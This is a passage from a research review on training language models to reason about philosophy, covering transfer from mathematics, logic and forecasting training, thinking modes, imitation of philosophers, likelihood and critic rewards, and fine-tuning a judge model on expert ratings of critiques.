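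Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out what the model already knew. They suggest that it had included less of the other three, so the model had to learn them. Their clearest example is the zebra puzzle, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. Three 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained on mathematics or science scored 1.00 or less out of 100, while GURU-7B, which had been trained on such puzzles, scored 39.40.

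If this is right, it matters how much good philosophy a model reads in pretraining. There is plenty of philosophical writing, but as Wei Dai noted, it is a small share of the data and much of it is unhelpful. So it is unclear whether philosophy would benefit from training on other subjects. Difficulty matters too, since scores on easy mathematics tests improved readily after training on other subjects, while scores on the harder AIME improved considerably less. Transfer might therefore bring a model to the level of a competent undergraduate in philosophy, but not much further.

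Skills learned on problems with one kind of answer seem to transfer more easily to other kinds of answer than to other subjects. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Principia Collection, 248,000 problems whose answers are objects such as equations, matrices and sets. Reinforcement learning on these problems also raised scores by 7.5 to 17.5 points on AIME 2024, which has numerical answers, and by 12.31 to 25.47 points on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice. The training problems and both tests are all within science and mathematics.

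The same paper also gives a reason to discount multiple-choice results. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.10 to 62.90 and that of Qwen3-235B from 69.33 to 55.58. In one example, Qwen3-235B had worked backward from the options, and without them it made false assumptions and overlooked valid cases. Several of the transfer results above come from multiple-choice tests, so they may partly reflect help from the options that a philosopher would not have.

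Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, found that models could restate a mathematical definition and still fail quizzes that required them to apply it. They argue that rewarding only the final answer teaches models to reuse familiar patterns. This would be a serious handicap in philosophy, where the question is often whether a concept such as manipulation or consent applies to a new case.

### Logic puzzles

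If philosophical argument is partly logic, training directly on logic might help. A program can generate unlimited logic problems with their answers, so the reward is reliable and easy to compute.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports training a model by reinforcement learning on synthetic problems at five levels of logical expressiveness, meaning how much the logic's language can state. The model averaged 49.39% on a set of ordinary reasoning benchmarks before training, and training at every level raised that score. The gains depended on the kind of logic as well as the amount of training. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor rewards that ignored correctness produced the same gains. Even the models trained on the deepest problems fell to random guessing once problems were about three times as deep as those in training.

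Training on invented facts also helps. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained on fictional questions, each requiring them to combine several facts, improved on similar questions about the real world. None of the facts overlapped, so the models can't have memorized the answers.

*Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) compares training on an existing set of logic puzzles with training on an automatically extended version of the same size. Training on the extended version led to scores 5.5 points higher on BBH, a broad reasoning benchmark, and 4.9 points higher on AIME 2025, but only 0.9 points higher on BBEH, a harder successor to BBH. In *LogiNumSynth* (2025), fine-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter model on synthetic problems that mix logic and arithmetic raised its score on FOLIO, a test of formal deduction, by 10.20 points.

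These models do seem to learn something general about following steps. It is less clear whether philosophy needs more of this. In the Aunt Dahlia argument, everyone agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, and the hard part is seeing which premise contains a moral claim. A generated puzzle has no such difficulty, because the program fixes what every sentence means. More skill at deduction probably wouldn't have settled the LMCA raters' disagreements either, which came mainly from differences of interpretation.

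### Forecasting

Forecasting is closer to philosophy in that a forecaster has to weigh considerations that point in different directions, decide how relevant each one is, and settle on a credence without proof. The outcome eventually provides a reward, usually derived from the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% receives a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

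In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on relevant headlines and questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. The model matched or surpassed OpenAI's o1 in accuracy, and its calibration improved greatly. In simulated trading on the market, its bets returned more than 10%.

In that experiment, the model was given its evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for evidence as well as forecast from it, using more than 2,100 questions whose outcomes were known. The model could search the web and read pages, but only those published before each question's cutoff date. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). A difference of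 0.002 on so few questions is too small to establish which model forecasts better. More impressively, the trained model achieved a similar score with 3 billion active parameters and at about 5% of the cost. Its advantage was greatest on questions where the betting crowd was undecided.

Such results need careful checking, because *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) warns that a search can turn up the outcome being predicted and that prediction markets favour certain kinds of question. A bigger problem for philosophy is that both groups scored their models on forecasts. A model could become a better forecaster by getting better at judging which of two arguments deserves more weight, which would also help it reason about free will. But it could also improve just by learning how often governments miss deadlines. Testing a model on LMCA before and after forecasting training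 would be an easy way to find out whether its reasoning about philosophy had improved.

### Conversation and moral cases

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured how well training transfers to requests that have no reference answer. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. One copy trained on mathematics problems and was rewarded for correct answers. Another trained on open-ended chat requests, with rewards from a model that predicts human preferences.

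On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests, the original model won 4.3% of comparisons, the mathematics copy 29.9% and the chat copy 61.2%. Training on mathematics helped, but its win rate was less than half that of direct training. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from several subjects, won only 30.3%, so more data didn't close the gap. The chat copy did almost as well as the mathematics copy on MATH500, a mathematics test (79.2% against 79.8%), even though it was never given a correct answer.

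This study is weak evidence about philosophy because AlpacaEval rewards the answers a judge model picks, and fluent writing presumably has a large effect on that choice. The chat copy kept its lead when Yin and colleagues used a different test that discounts length and formatting, so those don't explain the whole difference. But a well-organized answer containing a bad argument could still win.

*MoReBench* (2025) tests reasoning more directly by scoring what models write while thinking about moral dilemmas against a list of criteria. The 2025 models it tested averaged 41.5% on criteria about making reasonable trade-offs between conflicting considerations, and the best reached 65.1%. *MoReBench* concludes that the gains in mathematics and code have not fully generalized to moral situations. Low scores don't quite establish this, since the same models might have scored even lower without training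 on mathematics.

### Judging arguments with and without thinking

In the LMCA paper, Cooper and colleagues tested judgement of arguments itself. Many recent models can "think" before answering, which means writing out a long stretch of reasoning in a way that developers have taught them through reinforcement learning. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without thinking. The figures are ranking errors with 95% confidence intervals, and lower is better:

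| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 ± 0.017 | 0.086 ± 0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 ± 0.017 | 0.094 ± 0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 ± 0.016 | 0.112 ± 0.021 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 ± 0.019 | 0.111 ± 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 ± 0.020 | 0.118 ± 0.018 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 ± 0.022 | 0.135 ± 0.021 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.139 ± 0.022 | 0.138 ± 0.020 |
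| Qwen3-4B | 0.142 ± 0.017 | 0.149 ± 0.021 |
| Mistral Medium / Magistral Medium | 0.145 ± 0.022 | 0.141 ± 0.022 |
| Mistral Small / Magistral Small | 0.165 ± 0.024 | 0.150 ± 0.020 |

Thinking helped in six pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one. The largest change was 0.015, smaller than any of the intervals. Because both members of a pair rated the same critiques, an interval for the difference between them would probably be narrower than these, so there could be a small benefit that these intervals are too wide to show, but not a large one.

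Cooper and colleagues found this surprising, because they believe longer reasoning can improve the ratings. Their best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't generalize to conceptual questions.

That may be true, but the table is weak evidence for it. In the first six pairs, a setting switches thinking on or off in the same model, so any effect of mathematical training on the model's judgement could be present in both columns. The last four pairs compare separately released models and are more informative about training. The thinking version did slightly better in three of them. The results for OpenAI's models in the same paper are also evidence against the authors' guess. The reasoning models o1 and o3 had errors of 0.122 and 0.094, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't think first, had 0.146 and 0.127. Those models differ in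 other ways too, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

A 2026 comparison seems at first to contradict the table. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that reasoning reduced the ranking error of Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model, by 23%, from 0.0651 to 0.0501. It reduced the error of the open model Qwen 3.6-27B by 8%, from 0.1082 to 0.0997.

But "without reasoning" meant different things in the two tests. In the 2025 test, a model with thinking switched off still wrote out an analysis of the critique before rating it, as Claude Opus 4 did at some length in the Aunt Dahlia case. In the 2026 test, it had to give only a number. The two results are compatible, since the newer one shows that some reasoning is better than none and the older one shows that thinking adds little to an analysis the model already writes. The 2026 test was also small and reported no confidence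 intervals, and its two conditions averaged different numbers of attempts (for Opus 4.8, eight ratings without reasoning and three with it). To learn whether thinking has become more useful since 2025, someone would have to repeat the older comparison with a newer model.

Results on moral verdicts also show little change. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five leading models with thinking on and off. Agreement between the models was 0.78 in one condition and 0.79 in the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On the 21 scenarios that divided the models most, thinking raised agreement from 0.08 to 0.23, though the increase could be due to chance. Models can also agree with one another and all be wrong. Thinking did bring one improvement, making three of the five models more consistent in how they treated people from different demographic groups.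 The amount of thinking varied widely, from an average of 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

### Choosing rules of reasoning by their record

Carl Shulman proposes deliberately transferring good reasoning to philosophy, whereas the hope so far has been that it spreads there by itself. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan. Developers would train several very capable systems, each with its own *epistemic constitution*, or set of rules for forming beliefs. The constitutions might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, how strongly they favour simple theories over ones that fit the data better, and whether they rank judgements about particular cases above general principles. Developers would then put philosophical questions to the system whose constitution does best on questions with checkable answers.

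Researchers could also compare training methods on questions whose answers the experimenters know but the models can't look up or test. For instance, they could simulate an invented economy, describe it to the models without the decisive measurements, and have them argue about what a new tax would do. Success would depend on finding a good way to frame the problem, which makes the task closer to philosophy than a mathematics exam, where the methods are already known. Researchers would have to make sure that the models were reasoning about the economy and not guessing what its designers had in mind.

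Both ideas can remove faults that show up in checkable work. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of people who neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it. Someone who barely distinguishes a thousand deaths from a million will make bad forecasts and bad moral judgements, so selecting for good forecasts should help with both.

Cases are harder when two systems reason equally well from different starting points. For example, a system that follows evidential decision theory and one that follows causal decision theory can both answer every capability question in DTBench correctly. If developers instead had them play Newcomb's problem and compared their winnings, the evidential system would win much more. But defenders of causal decision theory reply that the game rewards people whom the predictor expects to choose irrationally. Before developers could use winnings to select a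 system, they would have to decide whether winnings are a fair test, which is part of what the two theories disagree about.

The weight a system gives to intuitions raises a similar problem. Experience corrects a physicist's intuitions, so a system that trusts them may do very well in physics. A system that trusts intuitions only where experience has corrected them would do equally well. Physics scores therefore can't show which rule a system follows, even though the two rules would lead it to treat intuitions about ethics quite differently.

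Bentham's Bulldog hopes that training very capable systems would also make their starting intuitions more accurate. Another suggestion is to combine the answers of several successful systems, so that the oddities of one constitution matter less. This would help more with independent errors than with mistakes that all the systems absorbed from the same human writing.

How much selection can help in ethics depends partly on what morality is. If moral truths are truths about what people would value after ideal reflection, then moral questions have empirical answers, even if those answers are hard to obtain. Researchers could have a group of people reflect on an issue for months, keep their conclusions secret, and test which models predict them. If moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, predicting those conclusions would show only that a model understands people. Bentham's Bulldog points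 out that we presumably can't verify which of these two views is right.

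## Teaching by examples of expert reasoning

If skill at mathematics and forecasting only partly carries over to philosophy, an obvious next step is to show a model how good philosophers reason. Developers then have to decide whether to show it finished papers, records of experts working through a problem, or decisions people made in live cases.

Finished papers are the easiest examples to obtain, because they already exist. One commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* wondered whether it might be enough to fine-tune on the work of Derek Parfit and David Lewis and on Shelly Kagan's lectures on death. These are excellent examples of philosophy, but published texts leave out the search that led to the result. An author who answers the Aunt Dahlia argument in print will explain what is wrong with the premise that all her beliefs are true, but probably won't mention having first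 suspected the other premise, or how they noticed that this was a mistake. A model that makes the same mistake needs examples that include those steps.

In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) asked 21 professional philosophers at American universities how they work. Little of the process the philosophers described appears in published philosophy. They said their ideas usually begin with a puzzle or tension that bothers them, often one they notice in conversation or while reading. Talking to colleagues then forces them to defend things they had taken for granted, and some rehearse both sides of an argument in their heads.

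Some books cut out even more. In *Just the Arguments*, Bruce and Barbone (2011) present 100 famous arguments as premises and conclusions, and name the rule of inference behind each conclusion. They recall that the arguments in almost any philosophy course they took as undergraduates fit on a few pages of notes. A model could learn the standard arguments from such a book, and what a valid step looks like, but not how anyone came up with the arguments.

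An expert could instead write out the whole search, including failed attempts. This takes much more work than rating, because the expert has to find an objection, test it, and describe many steps that people normally take without putting them into words. If that took three hours, which is only a guess, one record would take as long as 18 ten-minute ratings. Experts can also rate reasoning that they could not have produced themselves, which is one reason Carlsmith wants developers to collect evaluations as well as examples.

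Carlsmith prefers live cases because he is interested in philosophy mainly as a way to extend concepts to unfamiliar situations. Suppose an AI system has to ask a person whether some way of influencing people is manipulative, and can predict that one wording of the question will get a yes and another a no. Whichever wording it picks will influence the answer. A useful training example would show somebody deciding how to ask such a question fairly and explaining why. Court judgments are perhaps the closest published examples, since a judge has to decide whether a concept such as consent covers the facts of a case, but they also leave out the discarded drafts.

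### Imitating a single philosopher

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes an early experiment that shows how far a model can get by training on finished texts alone. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each question from the model without choosing the best ones. People then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

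Experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Ordinary participants, who had to pick the answer that came from a human philosopher, did little better than guessing.

The experts' difficulty in picking out Dennett's answers doesn't show that the model was nearly as good a philosopher as he was. They were looking for the answer he gave, which need not be the best one. Dennett had published on these subjects for decades, so a model could imitate him fairly well by reusing his vocabulary, favourite examples and known opinions. GPT-3 was also a far weaker reasoner than current models, so the experts should have found the task easy if sounding like Dennett had required reasoning like him. A harder test would have asked both Dennett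 and the model to answer an objection he had never met.

None of the philosophers whom Ye and colleagues interviewed was convinced that the models of the time could reliably help with serious critical thinking. Their complaints differed, with individual philosophers calling the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly". Ye and colleagues attribute these complaints to the models' lack of *selfhood*, by which they mean memory, beliefs and consistency, and of *initiative*, which includes curiosity. Some of the philosophers had hardly used a language model before and tried GPT-4 during the interview, so their opinions may rest on a few minutes' experience.

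Fine-tuning on books might help with selfhood, or at least with the appearance of it, because a book shows someone defending a view for hundreds of pages. Initiative looks harder to teach this way. The philosophers said that their work begins when they notice something puzzling, but when a developer turns a paper into a question and an answer, the model is given the question and doesn't practice finding one.

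### Learning the structure of arguments

Another approach is to train on the structure of arguments, without the author's prose. *syncIALO*, from the German research group DebateLab@KIT, is a collection of argument maps, which are diagrams where each node is a claim and each arrow means that one claim supports or attacks another. One map contains 511 claims. The group suggests training models to rebuild a map from a list of its claims, merge three maps into one, or repair a map with mistakes. Developers could also train a model to prefer the original map to a shuffled copy. For reinforcement learning, a program could check that the model's map has a valid format and the requested number of claims.

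The group proposes these exercises but reports no results from them. The maps were written by language models, so they are not examples of expert reasoning, and some of the arguments are poor. One map includes the claim that unstructured online discussion leaves students unable to engage with opposing views. The reply, which the map labels an attack, is that engaging with opposing views isn't essential for communicating well in situations where it is better to listen. That is true, but students will also be in situations where they have to speak, so the reply barely weakens the claim. A model that rebuilt this map perfectly would have learned which claim each argument targets, but not whether the argument succeeds. The automatic check is even weaker, since a nonsensical map with the right number of claims would pass it.

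*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can already do this kind of reconstruction. A language model extracted arguments from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, and experts filtered them. Some questions gave the premises and asked for the conclusion, and others did the reverse. In one example of the first kind, a premise is that if only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guaranteed perfect pleasure but cut you off from reality. Another is that refusing is not irrational, because friendship and knowledge have value of their own. The model should conclude that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

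Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on a scale where 1 means that a model listed all the right claims and no others. But much of the shortfall came from the format. Models often listed several conclusions when the reference had one, or split one reference claim into two correct halves and got no credit. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find, its score on those questions rose from 0.510 to 0.662. Removing the source passage made little difference to some models and improved the scores of others, which suggests that they had memorized these famous arguments.

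A model trained on such exercises could therefore raise its score a great deal by learning how many claims to list, without getting better at philosophy. Using less familiar arguments would at least prevent it from answering from memory. It is also unclear what a good score would be, because Kierans and colleagues had no human results for comparison and their judge model's grades agreed only moderately with a human grader's.

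### Scoring reasoning by the expert's text

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, several newer methods let the model reason in its own way and use the expert's text only to score the result. They assume that good reasoning about a question makes a good answer to it easier to predict.

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, applied this idea to novels. A model read a summary of the story so far, reasoned about it and wrote a plan for the next chapter. A second copy of the model, which stayed fixed during training, then measured how predictable the author's real next chapter was, with and without the plan. The measure is called perplexity:

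$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the expert's text, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th of its $n$ tokens (words or fragments of words). A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing each token from eight equally likely ones. The percentage improvement that comes from a piece of reasoning $z$ is

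$$I=\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x,z)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}\Big)\times 100$$

Gurung and Lapata gave a reward of 1 for an improvement of at least 2%, 0.9 for at least 1%, 0.5 for at least 0.05%, and 0 for anything smaller.

To see what this would do in philosophy, take the Aunt Dahlia argument and let the expert's text be the strong reply, which finds the moral claim in the premise that all her beliefs are true. Suppose that this reply has a perplexity of 8.00 when the model has done no reasoning. All the numbers here are invented:

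| What the model's reasoning does | Perplexity of the expert's reply | Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that "all her beliefs" includes moral beliefs | 7.60 | 5.0% | 1 |
| Wrongly finds a hidden "ought" in the other premise | 7.95 | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| Makes a good objection that the expert did not think of | 8.04 | −0.5% | 0 |

The mistaken reasoning earns half the reward because it mentions premises, morality and a disguised "ought", which also appear in the expert's reply, while the original objection earns nothing. This would matter less in mathematics, where correct solutions end in the same answer, but a philosophical position can have many good objections. Developers could reduce the problem by collecting several expert replies to each position and scoring against the closest one.

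Averaging over every token also dilutes the signal. The strong reply begins "The second premise", and "second" is nearly the only word that depends on having found the flaw. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) tries to fix this by giving more weight to tokens whose probabilities vary most between the model's attempts at reasoning. That would probably pick out "second", but it could also pick out a turn of phrase that some attempts happened to share with the expert.

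The evidence for likelihood rewards is mixed. In Gurung and Lapata's experiment, people who work in creative writing had an estimated 64.7% probability of preferring chapters based on the trained model's plans to chapters based on an untrained model's plans, but this estimate comes from only about 20 comparisons. The improvement in perplexity correlated weakly with people's preferences (0.33).

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared many versions of this reward and found a more serious problem. Rewarding the plain probability of the reference answer fails when the answer is long. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole text has a probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$, which is too small to learn from. The logarithm of that number is about −139, and a reward based on logarithms did work on long answers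 such as mathematical proofs, but only about as well as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model's written reasoning also shrank until very little was left. Making the model keep reasoning at length worsened its performance.

Their training also taught the model the reference answers directly, which may be why it stopped needing to reason. Gurung and Lapata's fixed copy of the model could not learn the chapters, so only a better plan could raise the reward. A fixed copy would probably help in philosophy too, because a model trained without one might only learn to predict expert answers, like the model that imitated Dennett.

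Likelihood can also help reconstruct the thinking that published texts leave out. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) start with a good piece of writing and have a model draft the thinking that might have led to it. The model then proposes new versions of one segment at a time, and the version that gives the finished text the lowest perplexity replaces the old one. The researchers fine-tune another model on the results, without reinforcement learning. They made 20,000 of these reconstructions, which would have been very expensive to commission from human writers. On writing tasks about politics and law, a judge model gave the fine-tuned model 70.57 out of 100. The score was 67.36 without the segment-by-segment search and 62.86 without any reconstructed thinking.

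But the model that improves the draft is given the finished text, so it produces an account of how someone could have arrived at it, and the dead ends in that account are made up. Wang and colleagues also prompted the model to use phrases such as "Hmm...maybe" and "Wait". Invented dead ends may be harmless in fiction, where a plan only has to lead to a good story. In philosophy, they could teach a model to write as if it had doubted a premise and resolved the doubt.

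*OPERA* (2026) adds reinforcement learning to a similar procedure. Whenever the model reaches a word that signals reflection, it proposes several next steps and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity. *OPERA* calls the resulting path "the most statistically probable and thus logically consistent progression". The inference from probable to consistent is hard to accept in philosophy. For example, the objection that a premise hides an "ought" is very common in discussions of facts and morals, so it is a probable next step whether or not it is correct.

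### Training against a critic

A reward need not depend on the expert's exact words. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train a model against a critic whose task is to tell its answers from an expert's:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. The critic compares this answer with an expert's answer to the same question, and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie.
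3. The critic earns 1 if it picks the expert's answer. The model earns 1 if the critic picks the model's answer by mistake. Both earn a fraction for a tie.
4. Reinforcement learning updates both roles, which a single language model plays, and the process repeats.

The option to declare a tie matters because a critic comparing two equally good answers could otherwise only guess, which would make the reward noisy. If a tie earns the critic a reward of 0.55, one of the values Cai and colleagues tried, its best strategy is to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is better.

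They tested the method on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, on general mathematics and on writing poems. The first two columns show the percentage of correct answers. The last shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's:

| Training | Countdown | Mathematics | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
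| Critic | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Checked answers | 57.7 | 66.2 | not applicable |

The results in mathematics are impressive because no program checked the answers during training. But a critic can learn to spot wrong answers in mathematics by solving the problem itself. The poetry result is closer to what philosophy needs, although it depends on GPT-5's judgments, and a judge's approval is better evidence that a poem is good than that an argument is sound.

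The critic has much the same task as the readers in the Dennett experiment, and the model can fool it in the same way, by sounding like the expert. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labelling all expert reasoning as good and all of the model's reasoning as bad teaches a critic to recognize style. It proposes counting the model's reasoning as good when it reaches the expert's answer, and adding expert reasoning with errors deliberately inserted to the bad examples.

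The test of reaching the same answer is hard to apply in philosophy, but the deliberate errors could be useful. Changing "second premise" to "first premise" in the strong reply to Aunt Dahlia keeps the style but breaks the argument, so a critic would have to follow the argument to tell the two versions apart. Subtler errors would be harder to make, because someone would need to be sure that each change made the argument worse.

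Wei Dai has suggested a different way to separate reasoning from style. Developers would fine-tune a model purely for persuasion, see how it changed internally, and somehow subtract that change so that the model relied less on techniques that are not valid reasoning. He offers this only as an idea to try. It could easily weaken the model's valid reasoning too, since sound arguments also persuade people.

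### Whose philosophy to copy

Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would teach a model to reason like particular people. Dennett denied that experiences have the private, indescribable qualities that many philosophers attribute to them, while David Chalmers argues that physical explanations of the brain leave consciousness unexplained. Reasoning that helps a model predict Dennett's writing will tend to make it worse at predicting Chalmers's, so the choice of training texts partly determines which conclusions the model reaches.

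Wei Dai objected that developers must either impose one tradition on everybody or reproduce all the disagreements. A commenter under his earlier post pointed out that the traditions disagree about what counts as good philosophy, as well as about conclusions. If a model wrote like Jacques Derrida, many English-speaking philosophers would call it bad philosophy, and some of Derrida's admirers would say the same about a model that wrote like those philosophers. The commenter's friends in the European tradition already disliked how "analytic" ChatGPT seemed. Wei Dai replied that he would like people to understand what both traditions are doing before they choose. If there isn't time for that, he expected developers to filter the data by their own taste in philosophy while "everyone else hopes for the best".

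Carlsmith had partly anticipated the objection in his essay. He accepts that different people might endorse different kinds of philosophy even after reflection, and compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" with "aligned to whom?", the question of whose wishes an AI system should follow. He argues that much of the technical problem stays the same however these questions are answered. He is right about the methods, since a critic can compare a model with Derrida as easily as with David Lewis, but someone still has to choose which kind of philosophy the model should learn.

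The comparison also works better for some subjects than for others. If ethics depends on what people would value after reflection, as Carlsmith thinks possible, then copying a group's way of reflecting could be what that group wants. But if there is a fact about whether insects are conscious, a tradition can get it wrong, and a faithful copy would then be wrong too.

Developers could label each example with its tradition and let users choose, but the model would still need a default for users who don't. Developers could also ask experts to rate how well one argument answers another. Such ratings convey less of a tradition than whole papers, which also convey their authors' conclusions, style and choice of topic. At least some of the LMCA raters could agree on a rating while disagreeing about the conclusion.

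## Training a model to judge arguments as experts do

An expert can rate an argument in minutes, but writing out the reasoning behind the rating takes much longer. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a 2026 attempt to train a model using only the ratings. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen 3.6-27B on LMCA, hoping it would rate unfamiliar critiques roughly as an expert would. One training set contained only 343 critiques, which, at ten minutes each, would take about 57 hours of expert work to rate.

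### A rating from a single digit

Model judges usually write out some reasoning before they rate a critique. This reasoning varies between attempts, so researchers have to collect several ratings of each critique and average them. Supervised fine-tuning of such a judge would also need expert reasoning to imitate, but LMCA contains few comments besides the ratings.

The researchers instead told the model to answer with one digit from 0 to 9. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The researchers took the probabilities of the ten digits, $p_0,\dots,p_9$, and used them as weights to average the digits. Dividing by 9 puts the average on LMCA's scale from 0 to 1:

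$$\hat r=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=0}^{9}k\,p_k$$

This rating is the same every time and takes one output token. It can also fall between two digits, so it can rank two critiques even if the model's most likely answer to both is 7.

Training has to move these probabilities toward the expert's rating, and the obvious ways of doing so have flaws. Take an LMCA position that recommends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. One critique imagines that Alice likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose, she should vote only for A, so she has to think strategically after all. Emery Cooper rated this critique 0.35 overall, which is 3.15 on the scale of digits. Here are two judges with invented probabilities, along with a target explained below:

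| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Judge B | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Target | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both judges average exactly 3.15, so both give a rating of 0.35. But Judge A treats the critique as mediocre, while Judge B assigns nearly all its probability to the critique being either worthless or perfect. Training on the average alone would not favor Judge A over Judge B.

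Treating 3 as the only right digit would fix that, but it would penalize an answer of 4 as heavily as an answer of 9. Expert ratings aren't that precise. Three other raters gave the approval voting critique 0.27, 0.29 and 0.35.

The researchers therefore spread the target over nearby digits in a bell curve centred on the expert's rating $r$, and penalized the model for departing from it:

$$q_k\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{(k-9r)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad L=-\sum_{k=0}^{9}q_k\ln p_k$$

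The $q_k$ are the target probabilities, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. The target in the table uses a width of one digit, chosen for illustration. Judge A's loss $L$ is then about 1.5, close to the lowest possible value of 1.4, and Judge B's is about 4.6.

The researchers justify the spread partly by the experts' uncertainty, but that may not be why it works. *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024) studied losses of this kind and attributed their benefits to easier optimization, not to the extra information in the distribution.

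The researchers left the model's 27 billion numbers fixed and trained a small addition called a LoRA adapter. Suppose one layer contains a 5,000-by-5,000 table of numbers. A rank-16 adapter, the size they used, adds to it the product of a 5,000-by-16 table and a 16-by-5,000 table, so training adjusts 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. They trained on five splits of the data into training and test sets, going through each training set three times (three *epochs*).

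### What improved

Training reduced the ranking error on test critiques in all five splits, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to a lucky split. The trained judge closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, and it often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is impressive because the judge answers with one digit, while both Claude models reasoned at length and the researchers averaged three ratings from each. The results can't show that the judge would agree with other experts, because many of the critiques have only Emery Cooper's rating.

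Three epochs turned out to be too few. The researchers trained for longer on split 4 only, with these errors on its test critiques:

| Language of the critiques | Original Qwen | Three epochs | Twelve epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

Training for twelve epochs cut the English error by 52%, compared with 31% for three epochs. The longer run used fewer critiques, 262 instead of 343, because the researchers set some aside for validation. The error on unseen critiques kept falling, even though the judge could by the end reproduce its training ratings almost perfectly, which is often a sign of memorization.

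Opus 4.8 scored 0.0501 in the researchers' preliminary test, but evidently on a different set of critiques, since the original Qwen scored 0.1082 in that test and 0.1106 on split 4. Comparing 0.0501 with 0.0532 therefore doesn't show that Qwen had nearly caught up. One split is also not much evidence for how well twelve epochs would do on the others.

Most of the improvement after three epochs was on weak critiques. One test set included 58 model-written and 42 human-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, Qwen gave the model-written ones an average of 0.72 and the human-written ones 0.62. It rated 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones 0.9 or above. After training, it rated none of them that high.

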